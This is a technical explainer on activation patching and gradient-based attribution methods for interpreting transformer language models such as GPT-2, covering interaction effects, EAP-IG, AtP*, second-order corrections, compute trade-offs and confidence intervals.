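INT is the amount by which the component's effect changes when everything that bypasses it switches from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. It is the last column in the table of gates. Measuring it takes one extra run per component, because all components share the two unpatched runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this raises the total from 146 to 290 runs per prompt pair.

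The PIE is "pure" in the sense that the component's output is the only clean information that reaches later layers. It still depends on context, because it measures the component's effect while the rest of the model processes the counterfactual prompt. Treating the PIE as the component's own contribution and INT as contamination would therefore be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not recommend removing INT, which they regard as useful information about how a component depends on the rest of the model.

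The term "natural indirect effect" can refer to either the denoising or the noising effect. When the clean prompt is the treatment, Pearl's definition gives the denoising effect, and the statistician Tyler VanderWeele's definition, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt, gives the noising effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use Pearl's definition but treat the counterfactual prompt as the treatment, so their natural indirect effect is also the noising effect. Stating which prompt the model ran on and which prompt supplied the activation avoids the confusion.

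### A name mover that almost disappears

The name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting both from 0) shows how large INT can be. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI pairs, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. L9H9 had a mean PIE of 2.575 logits and a mean INT of −2.281, so its mean noising effect was only 0.294.

The next table shows four runs that would give these numbers. The unpatched values, 3.5 and 0, are round figures chosen for illustration.

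| Prompt | L9H9 has its clean output | L9H9 has its counterfactual output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.500 | 3.206 |
| Three unrelated names | 2.575 | 0 |

The top row gives the noising effect, 3.500 − 3.206 = 0.294, and the bottom row gives the PIE. With these baselines, the clean output of L9H9 alone produces most of the logit difference, and so does the rest of the model without it. The head and the rest of the model together resemble an OR gate, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that the head contributes little.

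Other heads show different patterns. The table ranks them among all 144 heads by signed score, with the largest positive effect first.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | Noising effect | Rank by PIE | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
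| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The name mover L9H6 is a more extreme case than L9H9, because it appears to harm the task when judged by noising alone. One likely reason is that the negative name mover L10H7 depends on the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled all three name movers, L10H7 stopped harming the right answer and began to help it. Removing L9H6 may therefore also reduce the harm that L10H7 does to the right answer.

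The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by noising. The nine heads that detect the repeated name (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) are all in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them, L5H5, is in the top 26 by PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the three-name prompt has no repeated name for these heads to detect.

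The resampled names probably matter too. The metric compares the two names from the clean prompt, and usually neither appears in the counterfactual prompt. Restoring a signal about which name was repeated can redirect the name movers' attention, but it can't make them copy a name that isn't in the prompt. L9H9 has a large PIE because its clean output already contains the right name. On these pairs, denoising mostly finds heads that write the answer and gives little information about the heads that help select it.

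Each ranking includes circuit heads that the other leaves out. The top 26 heads by noising contain 19 of the 26 heads in the published circuit, and the top 26 by PIE contain 14. Together they contain 23, though the combined list has at least 35 heads. The other three circuit heads have clearly negative scores in both directions.

### When the directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings across tasks and models. The table gives the rank correlation over all attention heads, where 1 means the same order.

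| Task and counterfactual | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

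Some of the disagreement concerns heads that hardly matter. On IOI with three names, the heads ranked 32nd to 63rd by PIE all score between zero and 0.006, so their order is close to arbitrary. But this doesn't explain the large changes for L9H9, L9H6 and L8H6.

The pattern across tasks follows from a formula for INT. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream just after the component into the final metric. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Then

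INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. The inequality bounds INT in terms of the sizes of the two changes and the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number z, the metric is z², and z is 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Let the component add 2 to z and the bypass add 3. The metric is 25 with both changes, 9 with only the bypass, 4 with only the component, and 0 with neither, so INT is 25 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 12. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, and multiplying it by the two changes also gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

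INT is zero if Ψ is linear over the region, because the component has the same effect in any context. It is also zero if either change is zero. Agreement pairs differ by one word, which keeps both changes small, while the three new names in an IOI pair change much more of what the model computes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six IOI heads from their clean outputs to the counterfactual ones, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when the curvature is fairly even.

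The formula also implies that δ_B matters more for rankings than δ_M. For small changes, halving δ_M roughly halves both the component's effect and its interaction, so INT remains about the same share of the total. Halving δ_B reduces the interaction but does not change the PIE, so how far noising and denoising disagree depends largely on how much the counterfactual changes the rest of the model. The bound guarantees a small INT when the changes are small and the curvature is limited, but INT can also be small when the changes are large.

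The problem is almost absent in some test models. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an INT below 0.00001 for every pair of component and input in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that performs well on these models may still perform poorly on GPT-2.

### Does an effect carry over?

Researchers often measure heads one at a time and then use the scores to reason about several heads together. Suppose noising head B has an effect of 0.5. Kadu and colleagues show that patching one site at a time is generally not enough to determine whether B would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head A changed. A *site* is a place in the model where the researcher intervenes.

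To see why, summarise the two heads' outputs as numbers a and b, with clean values a₀ and b₀. Assume that b follows a along a straight line, b = ma + c, when B recomputes after a change in A. Patching A moves the pair along this line. Patching B changes b while a stays at a₀. Now take any theory of how the two outputs determine the metric and add a multiple of

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

If the researcher patches only one head, one of the two factors is zero. The original theory and the altered one therefore predict the same result for every single-site experiment. For example, let a₀ and c be 0 and m be 0.5. Patching only A to 1 moves B to 0.5, and g is 0. Patching only B to 1 also gives g = 0. Forcing both heads to 1 gives g = 0.5, so only this joint experiment can distinguish the theories.

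Kadu and colleagues call the differences that an experiment can't detect its *blind space*. If a theory can be any polynomial up to degree three, single-site patching on straight-line connections misses 30.0% of the possible dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. If B's output instead depends on A's through a normalisation formula, the hidden terms start at degree five. With a softmax, no polynomial term is hidden.

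Real connections are not exact lines or curves, so these proofs describe idealised cases. Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Single-site patching was always at least slightly sensitive to a cubic term, but it gave weak evidence about g. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of g was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites as when they patched one at a time.

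They therefore propose measuring the change directly. Let Y(u, v) be the metric with A forced to output u and B to output v, and let 0 stand for each head's clean output. The *transport contrast* is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is the effect of changing B's output to v when A outputs u, minus the same effect when A is clean. It is zero if the two effects are equal. Single-site patching gives Y(0, v) and Y(0, 0) but generally not Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), so each tested combination takes two extra runs.

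Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small, with four S-inhibition heads as A and three name movers as B. For each pair of heads on each prompt, they tried 256 combinations of outputs. In the median case, the root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. T was much larger for some combinations, and the largest T in each case had a median of 17.4% of that effect.

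Kadu and colleagues then registered limits on the size of T and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight templates. All eight templates met both limits, although they had chosen the limits after seeing the first results. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in IOI was inconclusive, because most of those heads' contrasts were too small to separate from numerical error by the required margin. Kadu and colleagues therefore call the finding exploratory.

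The 2.62% change is consistent with the INT of −2.281 for L9H9, one of the three name movers in this test, because the two experiments vary different things. For INT, everything that bypasses L9H9 switches from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one, including all the earlier layers and the other heads in its layer. The transport contrast changes the output of one S-inhibition head while the model runs on the clean prompt, so the other name movers can still supply the answer in every run.

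The transport contrast also sets the name mover's output directly, so it excludes the main route in the published circuit, in which S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend and therefore what they write. Patching an S-inhibition head alone lets the name mover recompute its output, so the small contrast does not justify adding the two heads' ordinary patching effects.

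## Approximating effects with gradients

Exact patching measures the effect of each component or edge with a separate run of the model on every pair of inputs. Gradient methods estimate all of these effects from a few runs, but the estimates for individual components can be badly wrong. Several refinements reduce the error, and they differ in how much extra computation they need.

### One backward pass for every component

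The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation measures how fast the metric changes as each number in that activation changes. A backward pass computes this gradient for every activation in the model by applying the chain rule from the metric back through the network. This takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

*Attribution patching* uses these gradients to predict what a patch would do. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation of component e gives

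Y(x, M(e, x′)) ≈ Y(x, M(e, x)) + (M(e, x′) − M(e, x))ᵀ ∇ₑY(x)

where ∇ₑY(x) is the gradient with respect to e's activation in the clean run. Rearranging gives an estimate of the patching effect:

S(e, x, x′) ≈ (M(e, x) − M(e, x′))ᵀ ∇ₑY(x)

The method uses one forward pass on each of the two inputs to get the activations, and one backward pass from the clean run to get the gradients. A dot product then estimates each component's effect. For the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, this takes three passes instead of the 158 forward passes required for exact patching.

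The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean value to its counterfactual one. Suppose instead that the activation is a single number a, the metric is exp(−a), and a is 0 on the clean input and 3 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0.050, so the true effect is 0.950. Attribution patching multiplies the size of the slope at a = 0, which is 1, by the distance of 3 and gives 3.0, about three times the true effect. The curve is almost flat at a = 3, with a slope of −0.050, so using the gradient there gives 0.149, about a sixth of the true effect.

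### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching the edge from sender u to receiver v changes only v's input, so the estimate uses the gradient with respect to that input:

S(u→v) ≈ (M(u, x) − M(u, x′))ᵀ ∇ᵥY(x)

The input to v is the sum of the senders' outputs, so the gradient with respect to that input is the same for every sender. In GPT-2 small, we can score all 32,491 edges by combining the changes in 157 senders with the gradients at 445 receiving inputs.

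Syed and colleagues compared approximate and exact scores on a task in which a small model completes Python docstrings. A straight-line fit explained only 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27) and had a slope of 0.531. A least-squares slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Since an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, a slope of 0.531 implies that the two sets of scores have nearly the same spread. Syed and colleagues took the slope as a sign that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are, but it does not establish this.

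Their better evidence comes from the individual edges whose effects were most overestimated. When they moved these edges gradually from clean to counterfactual activations, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as exp(−a) does. Even so, Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC, which searches edge by edge, on two of three tasks. Recovering a circuit requires ranking the important edges well, which is easier than estimating their effects accurately.

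EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Any component can have a gradient near zero at the clean input and still matter, if the metric is flat there but changes further along. *Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score input features, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path between two inputs. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

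S(u→v) ≈ (M(u, x) − M(u, x′))ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥY(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the two prompts. When m = 1, the only blend is the clean input, so the method reduces to EAP.

In the exponential example, suppose that a moves in a straight line from 3 to 0 as the input moves from counterfactual to clean. Dividing the path into five equal segments and taking the slope at each midpoint gives an average slope of −0.312 and an estimate of 3 × 0.312 = 0.936, close to the true 0.950. The formula above instead takes the slope at the end of each segment nearest the clean input, where the curve is steeper, and gives an estimate of 1.264. The choice of points accounts for most of this error with five segments, but hardly matters with many.

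Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits were about equally faithful for any number of steps m above 2, and they use 5. As possible explanations, they suggest that clean and counterfactual prompts are much closer together than the image and blank background of the original applications, and that EAP-IG may not need an accurate integral. Averaging the gradients at just the clean and counterfactual inputs takes even less computation, and it matched EAP-IG on five of six tasks. In the exponential example, this average is (3.0 + 0.149)/2 = 1.57.

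The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only at the clean input. Wu and colleagues still had trouble with it in Pythia-160M, because rounding turned some very small probabilities into zeros, which made the divergence infinite.

EAP-IG does not converge to the exact patching effect, however many steps it uses. Blending the inputs changes the whole model at once, whereas patching changes one component and leaves everything that does not depend on it clean. Suppose the metric is the product ab of two activations, both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching a in the clean run lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. The gradient with respect to a equals b, which is 1 in the clean run, so plain attribution patching is exact. Along the blended path, b rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so the EAP-IG estimate approaches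 0.5. This is halfway between the noising effect of 1 and the denoising effect of 0, because EAP-IG averages over contexts instead of measuring the effect in the clean context.

Integrating over activations avoids this. The researcher keeps the clean prompt and moves only one component's activation:

S(e, x, x′) ≈ (M(e, x) − M(e, x′))ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₑY(x, M(e, x′) + (k/m)(M(e, x) − M(e, x′)))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this estimate converges to the exact effect as m grows. But it needs m runs for each component, while exact patching needs only one. Marks and colleagues therefore move all the components in a layer's attention or MLP block together. This takes m runs per block, so the number of runs grows with the model's depth, and the components in a block can still affect one another's scores. Hanna and colleagues tested this version and found it roughly as good as EAP-IG over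 inputs.

They compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact edge scores in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG had a higher linear correlation with the exact scores on every task, always above 0.8. But its average error was only slightly smaller on most tasks, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better at identifying the top 50 or so edges, which usually matter most. On subject-verb agreement, for example, EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, and circuits without that edge failed completely. On IOI with the logit difference, circuits from exact scores soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both approximations levelled off at 0.6.

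### Weighting gradients by how far the activation moves

EAP-IG gives the gradients at all m points equal weight, although the component's activation may move a lot in one part of the path and hardly at all in another. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which weights each gradient by the movement that occurs there. Let x₀ be the counterfactual input, x_K the clean one, and the points between them evenly spaced blends. For a component or edge e,

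Conductance(e) ≈ Σₖ ∇ₑY(xₖ)ᵀ (M(e, xₖ₊₁) − M(e, xₖ)), for k = 0 to K − 1

Integrated gradients multiplies every gradient by the same amount, (M(e, x_K) − M(e, x₀))/K. It agrees with conductance if the activation moves at a constant rate. In the exponential example, suppose instead that a = 3s², where s runs from 0 at the clean input to 1 at the counterfactual. Halfway along the path, a has moved only from 0 to 0.75, so integrated gradients gives the steep part of the curve too much weight and tends to 1.51 as K grows. Conductance weights each gradient by how far a moves at that step, and tends to the true effect of 0.950.

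Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the metric is a sum of separate branches, f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂) + …, where each y depends on the input. By the chain rule, the conductance of y₁ equals the total change in f₁ along the path. Patching y₁ changes only f₁(y₁), so its patching effect equals the same total change. The branch with the larger patching effect therefore always has the larger conductance.

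Integrated gradients can reverse the order of importance. In Wu and colleagues' counterexample, the input moves from 0 to 3. Over the three unit intervals, the first branch's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the metric's slope with respect to that activation is 1, 0 and 1. The second branch's activation changes by 1 in each interval, and the metric's slope with respect to it is always 1/3.

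| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 2/3 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1/3 = 2/3 | 3 × (1 × 1/3) = 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

The first activation changes mostly where the metric is flat. Integrated gradients gives that interval only a third of the weight, so it overestimates the first branch and ranks it above the second. Wu and colleagues omit a factor when changing variables, so their figures for integrated gradients, 10/3 and 3, are three times too large, but the order is reversed either way.

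The theorem applies only to branches that add up. When the metric is the product ab, conductance and EAP-IG both give each activation 0.5. Conductance splits the total change of 1 between the activations, but patching each one separately has an effect of 1, for a sum of 2. Such interactions are common in a transformer because branches that add in the residual stream later pass through attention and MLPs together. Wu and colleagues evaluate CEAP mainly by showing that its circuits are more stable when the prompts are resampled, rather than by comparing its scores with exact patching.

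### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses and found two common causes of these misses. They consider a miss worse than a false alarm because exact patching can later rule out a false alarm.

Saturated attention is one case where attribution patching is inaccurate. An attention head uses a softmax to turn the match scores between a query and each key into attention weights. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its match score, with a steep middle and flat ends. Suppose the score is 6 on the clean input and −6 after patching. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the head stops attending to that position. But attribution patching uses the slope at 6, which is only 0.0025, so it predicts a fall of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

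Their solution, the QK fix, computes the softmax exactly and approximates only what follows. For a query, they combine the counterfactual query with the clean keys to get patched attention weights, then multiply the change by the gradient with respect to the weights:

S(query) ≈ (clean weights − patched weights)ᵀ ∇Y, with the gradient taken with respect to the attention weights

Keys are harder to handle because one key affects the attention weights of every later query. Recomputing everything for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method that takes time proportional to the square. The fix for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In their example from Pythia-12B, it caught most of the attention components that had been missed.

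The other cause is cancellation inside a single run. A component can raise the metric directly while lowering it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

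To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues' GradDrop method repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. If Ŝ_ℓ(e) is the estimate with layer ℓ blocked, the score on one pair is

(1/(L − 1)) Σ_ℓ |Ŝ_ℓ(e)|

Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.1/11 = 0.10. This matches the true total only by coincidence, since a 24-layer model would give 0.05. But in both cases the component scores much higher than 0.01, so the researcher is more likely to go on to patch it exactly.

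For the three MLP components that GradDrop helped most, the direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect, 12.2 times the total effect, and zero. The first two fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect to cancel, although its indirect effects through different layers could have cancelled each other. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both fixes AtP\*.

### Correcting for curvature

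Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take the Taylor expansion one term further. Let δ be the change from the clean to the counterfactual activation, g the gradient at the clean activation, and H the matrix of second derivatives there. Then

S = −gᵀδ − ½ δᵀHδ − Φ

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second is the leading part of its error, and Φ is a remainder of size at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how quickly the second derivatives change along the path. H is too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which can be computed with a second backward pass through the dot product of the gradient and δ.

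The error of a gradient approximation depends on the curvature of everything after the component. Zhang and Wang measured this curvature in three model families for MLP neurons patched before their activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature to correct the approximation gave errors above 750%.

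They conclude that fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete because they correct only local nonlinearities. That description is fair, but their evidence against AtP\* is limited. On Pythia-410M, their reimplementation of AtP\* lowered the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. However, they patched the heads' outputs in that test, and AtP\*'s QK fix applies to queries and keys.

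The correction can also make the estimate worse. In the exponential example, the first-order estimate is 3.0 and the curvature term is ½ × 3² × 1 = 4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K steps and recompute the correction at the start of each one. Five steps give 0.885, compared with the true answer of 0.950. The next table compares this method with midpoint integration on the same curve.

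| Steps | Midpoint integration | Second-order steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.669 | −1.500 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.885 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.935 |

For smooth metrics, doubling the number of steps cuts the error of both the second-order method and midpoint integration to about a quarter. But a second-order step takes two backward passes, twice as many as a midpoint step. With the same number of backward passes, the standard worst-case error bound is 16 times smaller for midpoint integration than for the second-order method.

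### How accurate the corrections are

Zhang and Wang tested the methods on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects over all heads. The integration in this table moves one head's activation at a time and uses ten points. They did not run it on the Llama model.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients |
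|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

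The correction usually helps a lot on IOI. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has a true effect of 0.765 and ranks 7th, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. One second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles the error, as in the exponential example.

The correction barely helps on factual recall, where a single step reduces errors by about 4% for the most important attention heads in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang also report a 72–90% reduction for the typical head, but most heads matter little.

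The integration results suggest that curvature is not the only source of error. Integrating while moving one head's activation along the path should converge to that head's exact effect as points are added, yet the error for Pythia-410M on IOI was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with thirty-five. The error probably has another source, such as a mismatch between what the estimate patches and what the exact measurement patches. These results also weaken the claim that five second-order steps beat integration with 3.5 times less compute, because that comparison uses the thirty-five-point result, and the ten-point result was more accurate and used less compute.

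What a researcher patches makes a large difference too. These are median errors over all the components tested in Pythia-410M:

| Component | Attribution patching | One second-order step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| MLP neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| MLP neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

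A researcher who scores neurons after the activation function therefore avoids most of the error at no extra cost.

### What a correction costs

By Zhang and Wang's count, their correction takes two backward passes per head for each step. That is hard to justify, because patching a head exactly takes only one forward pass. They call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B because it would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. But exact patching was feasible, since they used it on the same model's heads to measure the errors.

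The correction saves compute only if one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe a way to do this, which multiplies H by the changes in all the components at once and then reads off each component's part. For component i, that part is

½ δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

The sum includes i's interactions with every other component, but i's own patching effect depends only on the term with j = i. When the metric is ab, attribution patching gives the correct effect of 1 for each activation, and the combined correction changes it to 0.5. Like EAP-IG, the shortcut mixes a component's own effect with the effects of other components.

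The shortcut is fast. Scoring every edge in GPT-2 small on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds with EAP, 4.9 with EAP-IG and 5.8 with the second-order correction. Computing a separate correction for each of the 32,491 edges on each example would have taken longer. The timings are rough, since five second-order steps took less time (4.5 seconds) than one.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score that marks which estimates to distrust:

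R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|gᵀδ|)

R is the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 suggests the error could be as large as the estimate. In the exponential example, R is 4.5/3 = 1.5, which correctly indicates a large error. Starting from the counterfactual end also gives 1.5, but the estimate of 0.149 is then wrong by more than five times its own size. The score depends on the curve at one end of the path and cannot detect a steep section further along.

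On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 marked 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%. It also marked many others: 40% of all components were marked, and only about a third of those had errors that large. Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every component and correcting only the marked ones, which they say captures 97% of the benefit for 28% of the compute on IOI in GPT-2 small. But computing R already gives δᵀHδ, and therefore the one-step correction, so the score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

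### Changing the backward pass

Two other methods use about as much compute as attribution patching but change how the backward pass treats certain operations. Relevance patching (RelP), from Jafari and colleagues, replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its parts using a different rule for each kind of layer. The rule for normalisation layers, for example, treats the scaling factor as a constant, while an ordinary gradient includes the activation's effect on that factor.

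GIM, from Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient of the attention softmax. Because attention weights add up to 1, a head that attends less to one position attends more to others. If those positions carry the same information, the output hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation, so redundant positions get higher scores.

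Compensation also happens when a researcher patches a component exactly, so removing compensation from the gradient estimate can move GIM's scores away from the patching effect. This may explain why Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 comparisons. In a smaller test over heads in Pythia-410M, GIM was more accurate, with an error of 2.6% against 4.4% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits rather than to estimate the effects of single components.

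### Choosing a method for a budget

The table gives the number of passes per pair of inputs for GPT-2 small. The last column counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching or EAP | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of clean and counterfactual gradients | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| EAP-IG or CEAP, five steps | 6 | 5 | 16 |
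| AtP\* | fewer than 4 | 13 | 30 |
| Exact patching, all heads and MLPs | 158 | 0 | 158 |
| Exact patching, all edges | 32,493 | 0 | 32,493 |

For heads and MLPs in a small model, exact patching takes only about ten times as much compute as EAP-IG and has no approximation error, so there is little reason to approximate. Gradient approximations are necessary for edges, neurons and large models.

When compute is very limited, attribution patching on head outputs and post-activation neurons, with the logit difference as the metric, gives a reasonable first ranking. Adding the gradient at the counterfactual input takes little extra compute and helps catch components whose gradient is near zero at the clean input. EAP-IG with five steps is a well-tested default for edges. CEAP has a better theoretical basis when activations change unevenly, but Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both methods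 in their main experiments, so their results don't show how well CEAP works with five.

The QK fix adds little compute and is worth using whenever queries and keys are scored separately. GradDrop adds a backward pass for every layer, which makes sense if missing a component would be a serious error. The combined second-order correction takes about as much compute as EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and has a similar problem with interactions, so it is better used to check EAP-IG's results than to replace it.

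Whichever method produces the ranking, the researcher should use part of the compute budget to run exact patching on the highest-ranked components and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal important components that the gradient missed. Averaging over more pairs will not remove an error that has the same sign on every pair, but the researcher can correct it using exact measurements on some of the pairs.

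## Estimating the average from limited measurements

The mean of a component's scores over a sample of pairs can differ from μ because the sample is small or because the scores are inaccurate. Researchers need to know which source of error is larger before deciding how to allocate their compute.

### Sampling error and approximation bias

Let Ŝ be the score that a method gives a component on one pair, and let σ be the standard deviation of Ŝ over the distribution D. With exact patching, Ŝ equals S. With a gradient method, the two differ, and the *approximation bias* is the average difference:

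b = E[Ŝ] − μ

If μ̂ is the mean score over n independent pairs, its error splits into two parts:

μ̂ − μ = (μ̂ − E[Ŝ]) + b

The part in brackets is the sampling error, which averages to zero over repeated samples. When the equation is squared and averaged, the cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves the *mean squared error*:

E[(μ̂ − μ)²] = σ²/n + b²

The square root of σ²/n is the *standard error*, σ/√n. It halves each time the number of pairs quadruples, while b stays the same.

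Suppose a head has μ = 0.6, its exact effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a gradient method gives scores with the same spread but a bias of −0.1. The table shows each estimate's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error).

| Pairs | Exact patching | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 0.060 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

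An average over nine exactly patched pairs is as accurate as an average over an unlimited number of gradient scores. Exact patching takes more compute per pair, but in this example it is still more accurate for the same total compute. Scoring all the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs by attribution patching takes about as much compute as 4,000 forward passes, which is enough for exact patching on 25 pairs. The exact estimate would have an error of 0.06 and the gradient estimate an error of 0.10. For edges, 4,000 passes would not be enough for exact patching on even one pair.

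Some gradient error averages out across pairs. Kramár and colleagues found that their GradDrop correction helped less on distributions than on single pairs, because the cancellation it corrects tends to vary from pair to pair. An error that changes sign between pairs adds to σ, and its effect on the average shrinks as n grows. Only the part of the error that doesn't average to zero contributes to b.

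### Standard errors and bootstrap intervals

Researchers estimate σ with the sample standard deviation s, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of μ̂ ± 1.96 s/√n. With very few pairs, the multiplier has to be larger than 1.96. For example, the head with effects of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3 on three IOI prompts has a mean effect of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.46. The multiplier for three observations is 4.30, so the interval runs from −1.4 to 2.6. Because this interval includes zero, three prompts are too few to show whether the head helps or hurts on average.

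The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with simulation. The researcher draws n pairs from the sample with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the mean. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these means form a 95% interval. The scores are already stored, so this needs no further model runs. The bootstrap also works for medians and ratios.

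Neither method detects bias. In the example above, 1,000 gradient scores would give an interval of about 0.48 to 0.52 for a head whose μ is 0.6. Adding pairs would narrow the interval but not correct the error.

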